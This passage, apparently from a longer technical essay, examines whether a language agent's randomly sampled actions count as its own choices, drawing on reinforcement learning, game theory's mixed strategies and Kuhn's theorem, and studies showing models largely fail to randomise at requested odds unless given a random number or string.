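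Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the KL penalty changes what kind of thing the trained network is. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or shares it among outputs that tie. They object that this treats a language model as a policy for choosing the best action, when it is a generative model that should capture a range of outputs. With the penalty, training amounts to Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and π* is the posterior.

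If they are right, an escalation with a probability of 0.245 isn't necessarily a failure to take the best action, since the training target may have been to escalate some of these cases. But a target for the whole distribution gives no reason to treat one broken parcel differently from another, and the developers set that target when they chose the rewards and β.

Real training also leaves less variety than the formula might suggest. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that, on planning tasks, output diversity keeps falling without a penalty. Adding one preserves some of the original diversity but lowers training accuracy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, even the optimal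 distribution tends to be concentrated. This is unsurprising given the formula. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an output's odds by about 22,000, while two outputs with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, however uneven.

### The short corridor

A random policy can also be the best one when nobody penalises the agent for being predictable. In Sutton and Barto's short corridor, the agent starts on the leftmost of three squares in a row and loses one point per step until it reaches the exit at the right-hand end. The actions "right" and "left" work normally in the first and third squares, except that choosing "left" in the first square leaves the agent where it is. In the middle square they are reversed. All three squares look the same to the agent, so it has to use the same probability p of choosing "right" in each.

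An agent that always goes right moves back and forth between the first two squares forever. One that always goes left never leaves the first square. For anything in between, the expected total rewards from the three squares satisfy

v₁ = −1 + p v₂ + (1 − p) v₁

v₂ = −1 + p v₁ + (1 − p) v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1 − p) v₂

Solving these for the starting square gives

v₁ = −(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p))

The value is highest where p² − 4p + 2 = 0, which gives p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The agent then needs 11.7 steps on average. (The textbook prints the value as about −11.6.) An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin needs 12, so almost all the benefit comes from being random at all. Sutton and Barto compare the best policy with a common method that takes the action it currently rates highest but acts at random 10 per cent of the time. That method goes right with probability 0.95 or 0.05, depending on which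 action it rates highest, and needs about 44 or 82 steps respectively.

If the agent happens to draw "left" in the middle square, the move helps, but nothing it could observe favoured going left there.

An agent that remembers its moves doesn't need randomness. It can choose right, left and right again, and leave in three steps. Even if it doesn't know which of the three squares it started in, it can get out within five steps by alternating between right and left, beginning with right.

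A language agent normally has this kind of memory, because the sampler adds every token it draws to the text. After "right", the network scores the next move from a text that contains the word "right", so the first two squares no longer look the same. If the agent's record is complete, the corridor is therefore a poor argument for making it random. The problem could return if software trims old text from a long record. It could also return if several copies of an agent start from the same prompt and can't see one another's work. With greedy decoding, they might all look for the same bug in the same file.

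### Problems that need no randomness

The corridor is an exception to a general result. A problem always has a deterministic optimal policy if it has finitely many states and actions, the agent observes the full state, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, so that totals stay finite.

The reason is simple. Let q*(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. If the agent randomises in state s, it can expect

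Σₐ π(a|s) q*(s,a)

The expected value is a weighted average of the actions' values, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If a refund is worth 5, an escalation 3 and a question 1, the support agent's probabilities give an expected value of 4.15, while refunding every time gives 5. If several actions tie for the highest value, any mixture of them is optimal, and so is always taking the same one.

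This result doesn't apply to the corridor because the agent can't observe which square it is in. But even with partial observation, if the agent keeps its full history and has no opponent, the history can serve as the state and the averaging argument works again. The result also doesn't apply to the penalised objective, because the penalty depends on the probabilities themselves and the value of a mixture is therefore no longer an average of fixed values for the actions.

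Besides limited memory and a penalty of this kind, there are two other reasons for an agent to randomise. The first is to explore, since an agent that never asks the customer a question can't find out whether asking would have worked better. Sutton and Barto generally require a policy to keep some randomness while it is learning. The second is to avoid being predictable to an opponent who could exploit it, as in poker.

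Neither reason gives much support for randomness in the case of the customer with the broken parcel. Exploring on her case would benefit the company only if it learned from the results. She also isn't trying to trick the agent into an undeserved refund, as some customers may. If the agent knows the value of each action and a refund is clearly worth most, the decision problem provides no reason to give escalation a 24.5 per cent chance. That chance comes from how people trained the network and configured the sampler.

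### Where the agent ends

In the notation, whatever action the sampler draws is the agent's action, but Sutton and Barto's rule for separating an agent from its environment seems to put the sampler outside the agent. They treat anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's motors and an animal's muscles. The boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge".

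Nothing in a language agent can change the random number at will, so by this rule the generator belongs to the environment. The agent then sends the environment only a list of three probabilities, which is the same in both runs. On this reading, the agent's output in the second run was not an escalation.

But applying the rule strictly would remove most of the agent, because a deployed network can't change its own weights at will and the company sets the temperature. Sutton and Barto offer the rule as a way to set up learning problems, and they let engineers put the boundary in different places for different purposes. In one exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. They leave open whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these answers.

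Moving the boundary can still change a calculation's result. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that researchers can count the same processing step as part of the agent or the environment, and that value functions depend on which they choose. The random number is a similar example. Suppose a refund is worth 1 and the other actions are worth 0.

| What the state includes | Value of the state | Advantage of the action taken |
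|---|---|---|
| The text only; the agent refunds | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| The text only; the agent escalates | 0.665 | −0.665 |
| The text and u = 0.30; the agent refunds | 1 | 0 |
| The text and u = 0.85; the agent escalates | 0 | 0 |

If the state consists of the text alone, the agent did worse than its average when it escalated, and training would make escalation less likely. If the state also includes u, the agent did what its policy always does in that state. Its average there is zero, and escalating was no worse than that. The program and the runs are the same in both descriptions, so whether the escalation counts as a bad move by the agent's own standard depends on whether someone put u in the state.

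### Moving the random number outside

It is always possible to put the random number in the state. For any stochastic policy, there is a deterministic function f such that

a = f(s,u)

produces every action with the right probability when u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the support agent, f covers everything that the network and the sampler do, apart from generating u.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, extend a theorem about deterministic strategies to stochastic ones by rewriting each stochastic strategy as a deterministic one. For a problem with two actions, they give the strategy a random number r along with its history. The strategy takes the first action if r is no greater than that action's original probability, and otherwise takes the second. They make r part of the environment's state, and the environment supplies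 a new value after every step. The rewritten strategy has the same chance of taking each action as the original.

Ng and Jordan's *PEGASUS* (2000) does the same for randomness in the environment. A simulator usually draws the next state itself, but Ng and Jordan assume one with "no internal random number generator", so the user has to supply the random numbers. If an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and otherwise to another, the simulator returns the first state when the number is at most 1/3 and the second otherwise. They then add an endless list of random numbers to the starting state, and each step uses up the next number. Once the list is fixed, every transition is deterministic. The policy doesn't take the list as input, so its expected reward is the same as in the original environment.

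They tested every candidate policy on the same few lists of random numbers so that no policy would look better merely because it drew luckier ones. They tried the method on problems that included learning to ride a bicycle, and noted that it extends easily to stochastic policies through the rewriting that Kearns and colleagues had used.

Together, the two methods could move every random event in the support agent's case into a list made before the customer writes. The agent and its environment would both be deterministic from then on, and the value 0.85 would be another fact about the situation, like the date on the customer's order.

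Placing the random number generator inside the agent or outside it gives the same probabilities and the same expected rewards, so no number of reruns could distinguish the two descriptions. Someone who argues that the escalation was the agent's own because the randomness was inside it, or that it wasn't because the randomness came from outside, therefore needs another reason for placing the generator on that side of the boundary.

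The rewriting doesn't prove that the generator is outside the agent, because any part of the system can be treated the same way. An engineer could write a = F(s, u, θ, T) and treat the network's weights θ as another outside input, but nobody would conclude that the network has no part in the action. Removing u also doesn't leave the network as the only chooser, because f still includes the sampler's temperature, its truncation and its lookup that turns a number into an action.

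The rewriting makes it easier to see a difference between the weights and the random number. Kearns and colleagues draw r independently of everything earlier, so it carries no information about the history. Likewise, u carries no information about the parcel. If the agent's action responds to the complaint at all, it does so through f, which depends heavily on the weights. The equation is compatible with the view that choosing means responding to reasons, on which u can be treated as a circumstance in which f operates. It is also compatible with the view that choosing means settling which of several open options to take, on which f can be said to settle nothing until it receives u.

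It also guarantees only the probabilities, since listing the actions in another order gives a different f with the same odds.

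## Mixed strategies and decisions left to chance

The support agent gained nothing by being unpredictable, because the customer with the broken parcel wasn't trying to outguess it. It might have gained something against an opponent who was. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, explains why someone would deliberately leave an action to chance.

A pure strategy is a plan that fixes one action for every situation a player might face. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such plans. The player draws one plan before the game starts and then follows it. A behaviour strategy gives the probability of each action at each decision point, and the player draws an action each time she reaches one, much as an agent with a stochastic policy does. If each player moves only once, mixed and behaviour strategies are the same.

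### Matching pennies

Two players each put down a coin at the same moment. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | Row +1, Column −1 | Row −1, Column +1 |
| Row shows tails | Row −1, Column +1 | Row +1, Column −1 |

If Row always shows heads, Column will show tails. Row would then do better with tails, Column would switch to heads, and so on. So no pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own.

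Suppose Column shows heads with probability q. Row's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Heads is better for Row if q is above one half, and tails is better if q is below it. The two are equally good only when q = 1/2, so Row is willing to mix them only then. The same calculation for Column shows that Row must also show heads half the time. In the only equilibrium, each player in effect tosses a fair coin and wins nothing on average.

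This indifference occurs in every mixed equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, prove that a mixed strategy is a best reply only if every action it might produce is a best reply by itself. If one action were worse than another, the player could gain by shifting probability to the better one.

Row has a good reason to toss the coin, because a fair toss guarantees an average of zero whatever Column does, while a player who always shows heads loses every round to anyone who notices. But when the coin comes up heads, Row has no reason to show heads rather than tails. If Column mixes evenly, Row doesn't need the coin at all, since always showing heads would also earn an average of zero.

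The probabilities in a mixed strategy don't measure how good the actions are. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's games, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each gets 2 for meeting at her own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 for missing the other person. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to her own favourite with probability 2/3, although both events are worth exactly 2/3 to her. Those odds make the other person indifferent between the two events.

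By contrast, the sampler gives higher-scoring actions higher odds. If the scores measure how good the actions are, the escalation can't be a move in a mixed equilibrium, because an equilibrium player never takes the worse action.

### What the odds describe

The obvious interpretation of a mixed strategy is that the player decides to use a random device, which Osborne and Rubinstein call the naive interpretation. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, had already argued that the conventional interpretation of "strategy" is inconsistent with how game theorists apply the term. According to the lecture notes, a child playing a version of matching pennies probably isn't choosing at random, but guessing what the other child will do or trying to mislead them. Osborne and Rubinstein accept that people sometimes randomise on purpose, as tax authorities do with audits,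 but argue that mixed strategy equilibrium doesn't capture the motive. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know its strategy, and it isn't indifferent between auditing often and auditing rarely.

A version with the support agent shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a customer with a genuine claim can add $40 that the company doesn't owe her. The agent can pay at once or spend $5 of the company's money to check the claim. If a check uncovers the exaggeration, the company refuses the extra $40 and closes her account, which she counts as a $60 loss. She is indifferent between exaggerating and claiming the true amount if the agent checks 40 per cent of claims (0.6 × $40 = 0.4 × $60). The company is indifferent between checking and paying at once if customers exaggerate one claim in eight ($40/8 = $5). In that equilibrium, the company loses an average of $5 per claim.

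Suppose the company can announce its rate of checking and customers believe it. At 41 per cent, exaggerating no longer pays, and the company's average cost falls to $2.05. At 39 per cent, exaggerating pays again, and if every customer did it, the average cost would be $26.35. The company therefore has a strong reason to choose 41 per cent. But once it has done so and customers have become honest, each check wastes $5, so the company has a reason to skip every check that comes up. If the draw selects a particular customer, nobody chose to check her specifically, although the company chose to run the draw.

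Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered an interpretation that removes the random device. Each player has small private likes and dislikes that the payoff table omits, and these decide what she does. In matching pennies, suppose each player gets a little private pleasure from showing heads, worth anything from 0 to ε, with every value equally likely. Row shows heads if the pleasure is more than 2(1 − 2q), and Column shows heads if it is more than 2(2p − 1), where p is the probability that Row shows heads. Solving the two conditions together gives

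p = 1/2 + (ε² + 4ε) / (2(ε² + 16))

q = 1/2 + (ε² − 4ε) / (2(ε² + 16))

With ε = 0.1, Row shows heads whenever the pleasure is worth more than 0.049, which happens 51.3 per cent of the time, and Column shows heads 48.8 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.01, the figures are 50.1 and 49.9 per cent. The frequencies approach those of a fair coin, although neither player tosses one and each strictly prefers her choice except exactly at the cutoff. According to Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem*, almost all mixed equilibria are limits of this kind. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) extends the approach to games with several moves by adding private random amounts to the payoffs at every possible end of the game.

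If Harsanyi's account is right, the player chose heads, and for a reason, however slight. The sampler's draw can be made to look the same. The sampler can add −T log(−log uᵢ) to each action's score, where uᵢ is a separate random number for each action, and select the action with the highest total. This gives every action exactly its softmax probability. The agent then appears always to do what it most prefers, with preferences that shift at random. But the shifts come from the random number generator, and following them benefits neither the network nor the customer. They are also large enough that escalation, which started a full point behind a refund, still had the highest total in 24.5 per cent of cases.

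Osborne and Rubinstein also discuss players who act on private information that doesn't affect their payoffs, such as a manager whose decision depends on what he had for breakfast. They find it hard to accept that deliberate behaviour depends on irrelevant factors, since people usually give reasons for their choices. They add that such behaviour is fragile, because a rise in the price of eggs could change how often the manager takes each action. The sampler avoids this fragility because engineers designed its generator to keep the frequencies steady. But the objection about irrelevant factors still applies fully, since u has nothing to do with the broken parcel.

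A third interpretation moves the randomness from the player to the population she comes from. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, treats a population in which a fraction p of members take an action as equivalent to one in which every member takes it with probability p. Of a thousand support agents, 665 might always refund, 245 always escalate and 90 always ask, with each customer assigned to one at random. No agent then acts randomly, and 0.245 is the share of agents that always escalate. The escalation therefore looks more like the act of the agent that escalated, although that agent had no part in being assigned the customer.

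Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) treats the odds in a mixed strategy as other players' beliefs. Rowena and Colin each choose a definite action, and the mixture attributed to Rowena is Colin's conjecture about what she will do. If each knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational, then Colin can rule out any action of Rowena's that isn't a best reply to what she expects of him. Rowena can do the same for Colin's actions, so the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Rowena is still indifferent between the actions Colin thinks she might take, which explains why he can't tell what she will do. She may have her own reasons for choosing heads, or may simply pick it. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this makes equilibrium a weak prediction, because it implies only that each player will take some best reply.

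An engineer who doesn't know the generator's state could likewise treat 0.245 as her own conjecture about the next run. But Rowena would show heads whatever Colin believed, whereas the sampler uses 0.245 to select the action. Aumann and Brandenburger do allow for players who literally randomise, and who know the mixture they chose but needn't know the resulting action. The network is in roughly that position just before the draw, when it has computed the scores but no action has been selected.

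*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines the private-information approach with the older idea that players mix to conceal their plans. The paper considers players who each think there is some chance that the opponent will find out their mixed strategy. In matching pennies, this chance makes Row strictly prefer to use a fair coin. If Row plays heads with probability 0.6 and Column finds out, Column will show tails and Row will lose 0.2 on average. Once the coin has landed, however, Row still has no reason to prefer heads to tails.

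A random signal can give someone a reason to choose a particular action if it carries information about what someone else will do. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a game in which a random device selects one of three equally likely states and each player learns only part of the result.

| State | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | B | L | 7, 2 |
| y | T | L | 6, 6 |
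| z | T | R | 2, 7 |

Player 1 learns only whether the state is x, and player 2 learns only whether it is z. If player 1 learns that the state isn't x, player 2 is equally likely to play L or R. T then yields an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while B yields 7 against L and 0 against R, an average of 3.5. Player 1 therefore has a reason to follow the signal, and so does player 2. Each averages 5, compared with 4⅔ if they mix independently. The support agent's u is not such a signal, because it carries no information about anyone else's plans.

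### One draw at the start or one for every token

The population interpretation applies to seeds. A seed, together with the network and the temperature, fixes what the agent would write in reply to any message. Drawing a seed at the start therefore picks one deterministic agent from a huge population, which is a mixed strategy. If the sampler instead takes a fresh random number for each token from a source that nobody fixed in advance, the agent follows a behaviour strategy.

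The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, meaning that she never forgets what she has observed or done. For every strategy of one kind, there is one of the other kind that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do.

The two-step version of the parcel case illustrates the conversion. The agent first writes either that the damage qualifies (probability 0.75) or that the photographs are unclear (0.25). It then refunds with probability 0.80 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives a population of agents that never randomise.

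| Deterministic agent | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| Writes that the damage qualifies, then refunds | 0.600 |
| Writes that the damage qualifies, then does something else | 0.150 |
| Writes that the photographs are unclear, then refunds | 0.065 |
| Writes that the photographs are unclear, then does something else | 0.185 |

A full plan would also specify what the agent would do after the sentence it doesn't write, but that doesn't affect the run. Agents that write about unclear photographs make up 25 per cent of the population, and agents that write about them and then refund make up 6.5 per cent. Dividing 0.065 by 0.25 gives 26 per cent, the original probability of a refund at that point. Real seeds have too few possible values to reach every plan, so in practice the match is very close but not exact.

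Kuhn's theorem requires perfect recall, and Sutton and Barto's short corridor shows why. An agent without memory has only two pure strategies there, always right and always left, and neither reaches the exit. Drawing one of them at the start therefore doesn't help, but the agent does get out if it draws a direction at every step. A language agent usually has perfect recall. If software trims the text, however, a seeded generator can behave differently from a plan drawn at the start, because it produces a new number at each step and its state therefore keeps a kind of count that is no longer in the text.

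Kuhn's theorem makes it hard to defend the view that a language agent decides at every token because each draw closes off some options. The options close one at a time when the random numbers are fresh, but with a seed, one draw closes them all before the customer has written anything. Either way, the agent refunds in 66.5 per cent of cases and mentions unclear photographs in 25 per cent. If deciding means settling what happens, then the number of decisions an agent makes depends on when somebody drew the random numbers, and no statistics of its behaviour could reveal that number.

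Even a seeded agent has no stored list of replies, so the network still weighs the options at every token. This repeated weighing is a better basis than the sampler's draws for the claim that the agent decides token by token.

### Choosing to toss the coin

People sometimes pay to leave a decision to chance. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. On some questions, the students could also pay one token, worth five cents, to have a computer flip a simulated coin that would assign them one of the two lotteries. Twenty-nine per cent chose the coin at least once.

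The students paid for the coin mostly when the choice was difficult. One hard question offered a choice between a lottery that paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and one that paid 16, 16, 94 or 94, with all four outcomes equally likely. On hard questions, 24 per cent of the students paid for the coin at least once, compared with 8 per cent on easy ones and 4 per cent where one lottery was better by any standard. The 4 per cent gives a rough idea of how many coin choices were simple mistakes.

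Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay for a coin toss to choose between two lotteries, because the toss is worth the average of the two, minus the fee. Agranov and Ortoleva think that most of their subjects wanted to randomise. When subjects were asked the same question three times in a row, and knew in advance that they would be, 71 per cent still gave different answers to at least one question. Most of them said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. The inference from repeated questions assumes that people's tastes don't shift between repetitions. Paying for a coin toss is better evidence, since shifting tastes alone wouldn't make anyone do it. Agranov and Ortoleva also cite Dwenger and colleagues, who found that between 15 and 53 per cent of subjects chose lotteries over the available allocations, and who linked this to a wish to avoid responsibility.

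A student who paid for the coin chose it over both lotteries. She didn't choose which lottery she got from the toss, and she couldn't exchange it. Outside the laboratory, people can often reject the result. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between two restaurants can go to the other one if the result disappoints her. If she accepts the result, even passively, she has made a second decision, because she would have overruled it if she had disliked it enough.

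A language agent has a limited version of this freedom to reject the result. In the two-step parcel case, the agent still refunds 26 per cent of the time after the sampler draws the sentence about unclear photographs. The network can't delete that sentence, but it can give a high score to a correction, which the sampler would still have to draw. Once the sampler has drawn the last token of an escalation, however, the software carries it out.

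A counterpart to the decision to toss a coin is harder to find in the agent, since the operator or the model's provider usually sets the temperature. Even the operator may never have decided to leave refunds to chance. It may have kept the default temperature because the provider recommends it for better text, accepting random wording and getting random refund decisions as a result, whereas a company that checks a random 41 per cent of claims has thought about why it selects them at random.

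The network affects how much the sampler leaves to chance, but similar scores for different options aren't evidence of a decision to randomise. They could equally come from uncertainty about the case or from the training data. Probabilities that change with the reasons for randomising would be better evidence. For example, an agent that had decided to randomise would give checking a probability near 0.41 if it were told to check 41 per cent of claims at random to deter exaggeration, and it would stop checking if it learned that customers could no longer exaggerate.

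A random-number tool would separate the agent's randomising from the operator's. In Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the experimenter sets the temperature where the provider allows it, but the model's output determines whether it requests a random number and whether it follows the result. A support agent with such a tool could toss a coin in much the same sense as the student or the diner, although the tokens requesting the toss would still come from the sampler.

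## Whether language models can randomise on purpose

A company that wants its support agent to check 41 per cent of claims at random could give the agent a random-number tool or write the figure into the instructions. The sampler draws a random number for every token, but the written instruction works only if the network can set its scores so that "check" comes up 41 per cent of the time. In most experiments so far, models have failed to do this unaided. They do much better when a random number appears in the text before they answer.

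### Asking for a probability

Foster tested six models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have open weights, so he could run them himself and set the temperature. He used Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash through their providers.

The simpler of his two tasks has no opponent and no prizes. The prompt offers two letters, such as J and F, and instructs the model to choose one with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. Foster used nine values of π, from 1/100 to 99/100. Since models often favour certain letters or the first item in a list, he wrote 12 versions of each prompt, using three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the two probabilities, and both orders. For each value of π, the open models gave 480 valid replies (40 per version) and the other three models gave 120 (10 per version). Every reply came from a fresh conversation.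 The model returned only a letter when reasoning was off, and wrote out its thinking before naming its choice when reasoning was on.

With reasoning on, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies to prompts with unequal probabilities. Haiku and Gemini did the same in all 960 of theirs. Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times in 960 and Nemotron 46 times in 3,840. Had they matched the probabilities in the prompts, they would have chosen it about 166 and 666 times. At even odds, Gemini chose the named letter 51 per cent of the time overall, but 35 per cent when the prompt listed that letter first and 67 per cent when it listed it second.

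Qwen3.8's average error over the nine probabilities rose from 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first. Gemma 4 was just as rigid without reasoning, choosing the likelier letter in all 23,040 immediate answers across six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. When Nemotron answered immediately, it favoured whichever letter the instruction attached π to, choosing that letter 56 per cent of the time even when π was 1/100.

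Older models behave similarly. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. All eight switched almost completely from "0" to "1" when the target probability passed about 50 per cent. When the target was 45 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls, and raising the temperature to its maximum of 2 had essentially no effect. The same model strongly preferred "sun" to "moon" at even odds, but never chose "sun" when the stated probability of "sun" was 49 per cent. The stated probabilities therefore affect the answer mainly by showing which option is more likely.

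Always giving the more likely letter would be a sensible way to predict someone else's draw. If a device selects F 70 per cent of the time, always guessing F is right 70 per cent of the time, while guessing F at random 70 per cent of the time is right only 58 per cent of the time. The failure to randomise is visible only across many replies, because either letter is a possible result of mixing correctly. Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on problems with one checkable answer caused or amplified the tendency.

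### Why the last draw has little to decide

The sampler can produce J 30 per cent of the time only if the network gives J a probability of 0.3 when the model answers. At a temperature of 1, this requires F's score to be 0.85 higher than J's, because exp(0.85) is about 0.7/0.3. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the gap between GPT-4o's top two scores on similar tasks at 3.75 to more than 16. With a gap of 14, the second option has a probability of less than one in a million at a temperature of 1 and about one in 1,100 at a temperature of 2. A 70 to 30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the provider allows at most 2.

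Such a temperature would ruin the output anyway. At T = 17, a token that scores 30 points below the top one is still about a sixth as likely to be sampled, and a vocabulary may contain so many of these tokens that the sampler would rarely pick either letter. In Foster's data, Gemma 4's immediate answers to the probability task never included the less likely letter at T = 1.5, and this problem had already begun at T = 2, where only 80 per cent of the answers were valid.

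When a model reasons first, the sampler makes many draws before the answer, and any of them could change it. The answer could therefore vary from run to run even if the reasoning had always settled it before the last draw. But to follow the instruction in that case, the lines of reasoning that end in J would need a combined probability of 30 per cent. Some models seem to try to achieve this by making up the result of a random draw. Foster searched the reasoning for phrases that state such a result and found them in 82 per cent of Nemotron's replies and 65 per cent of Gemma 4's. The search also found statements that the model can't produce a random outcome in 88 per cent of Nemotron's replies, so many of them must contain both.

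An imagined draw would work if the imagined numbers were spread evenly. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent. Its random numbers between 0 and 1 averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If those numbers roughly follow a bell curve, a rule of choosing J whenever the number is below 0.3 would select J about 1 per cent of the time, and a threshold of 0.7 would select it about 91 per cent of the time. A model could therefore apply the rule correctly and still nearly always give the likelier answer. In line with this, leading GPT-4o through a sampling algorithm step by step reduced its total variation distance from the target only from 0.52 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

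When Jang and colleagues asked the same model to write down the probabilities instead of choosing, its distance was 0.03. The prompt had stated those probabilities, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. A better test used 100 survey questions whose results were not in the prompt. GPT-4o's direct estimate of how the public had answered was off by 0.22, while its pooled answers when playing 100 different respondents were off by 0.46.

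Part of the problem comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared assistants with their base models in three families, and the assistants were further from the targets on average in all three. For OLMo 2, whose makers released the model at every stage, the distance from the targets rose from 0.236 to 0.321 after training on example answers, to 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, since the assistant version of Mistral also got worse and its public description mentions no such stage. The results don't justify the "cannot" in the paper's title, because the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.02 of a 70 to 30 target, closer than its base model, though it missed the other four targets badly.

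### Choosing with a record of earlier choices

A model that can see its earlier choices can also hit a target rate by balancing new choices against old ones. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row, with the same stated probabilities and a list of its earlier choices. At even odds, five of the six models came within about five percentage points of 50 per cent, but by switching letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin switches half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which independent draws would produce in about 12 of them.

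Alternating can't produce a probability of 1/3, so Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 kept to a quota for each letter instead. Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, while random choice would give about 12 such sequences. The other four models almost always chose the likelier letter.

Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections within a single reply. When they asked for two answers with a 49 per cent chance of "1", the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". When they asked for ten answers with a 15 per cent chance of "1", most models usually gave exactly one "1", a result that independent draws would produce in only 35 per cent of replies. Qwen 3 gave no "1" in 98.8 per cent of its replies.

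*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes sample generation as a surprising strength of language models, because their samples sometimes fit the target distribution more closely than those of a true random sampler. But a very close fit may mean that the model is filling quotas. In a hundred independent draws, the count of an outcome with a 30 per cent chance typically differs from 30 by four or five, so a source that produces exactly 30 every time isn't drawing independently.

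The difference matters when there is an opponent. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had pairs of models play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies, with a prompt that named the 50/50 equilibrium. The three larger models came very close to a 50/50 split by alternating. In some runs with greedy decoding, one player won every round even though both players chose each side exactly half the time. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, drifted towards one side, about as far as if both players had chosen it a little over 70 per cent of the time. Foster cites this study as finding that models lock into near-pure actions, but in the study's current version only the smallest model does so.

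With a record, the network can therefore partly control how often each option comes up. It does this by counting, so anyone who sees the same record can often work out the next choice.

### Giving the model a number

In another condition, Foster told the models that a tool was available if they found it useful. The tool returned a number from 0 up to but not including 1, with no advice about how to use it. On the probability task, all six models used it in all or nearly all of their decisions. The table gives their average errors in percentage points. The last column gives the error that perfect mixing would produce in samples of the same size.

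| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.63 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.37 | 1.37 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 | 1.3 |

In 4,088 of its 4,320 decisions, Gemma 4 chose the named letter if the number was below π and the other letter if it wasn't. The remaining 232 decisions fitted the mirror image of that rule, which gives the same odds. The network performs the same lookup on a number in the text that the sampler performs on u. The sampler still draws the final letter, but by then the text has made one letter close to certain. This procedure relies on the same tendency towards certainty that spoils unaided mixing.

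A model can also get its number from the sampler, without a tool. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) uses a prompt that tells the model to write a random string and then compute its answer from that string. Suppose a support agent has to check 41 per cent of claims and writes "k7Qp". The standard character codes are 107, 55, 81 and 112, which add up to 355. Dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 55, and since that isn't below 41, the agent pays the claim without a check.

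The string doesn't have to be very random, because adding up the codes of many characters reduces the effect of their biases. If each character independently has an 80 per cent chance of having an even code, the sum of ten codes has a 50.3 per cent chance of being even. Characters in a string that a model writes aren't independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for strings whose characters depend on earlier ones, using a more elaborate calculation called a hash. The models they tested found such methods themselves, mostly adding up codes when the options were equally likely and often switching to a hash when they weren't.

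When the target was 30 per cent heads and 70 per cent tails, the method cut DeepSeek-R1's error, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, from 0.070 to 0.0015. An ordinary pseudorandom number generator scored 0.0019. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, the model roughly broke even when it used the method and lost more when it was only told to choose at random. The method can fail if a model uses only the first character of the string or is too weak to do the arithmetic.

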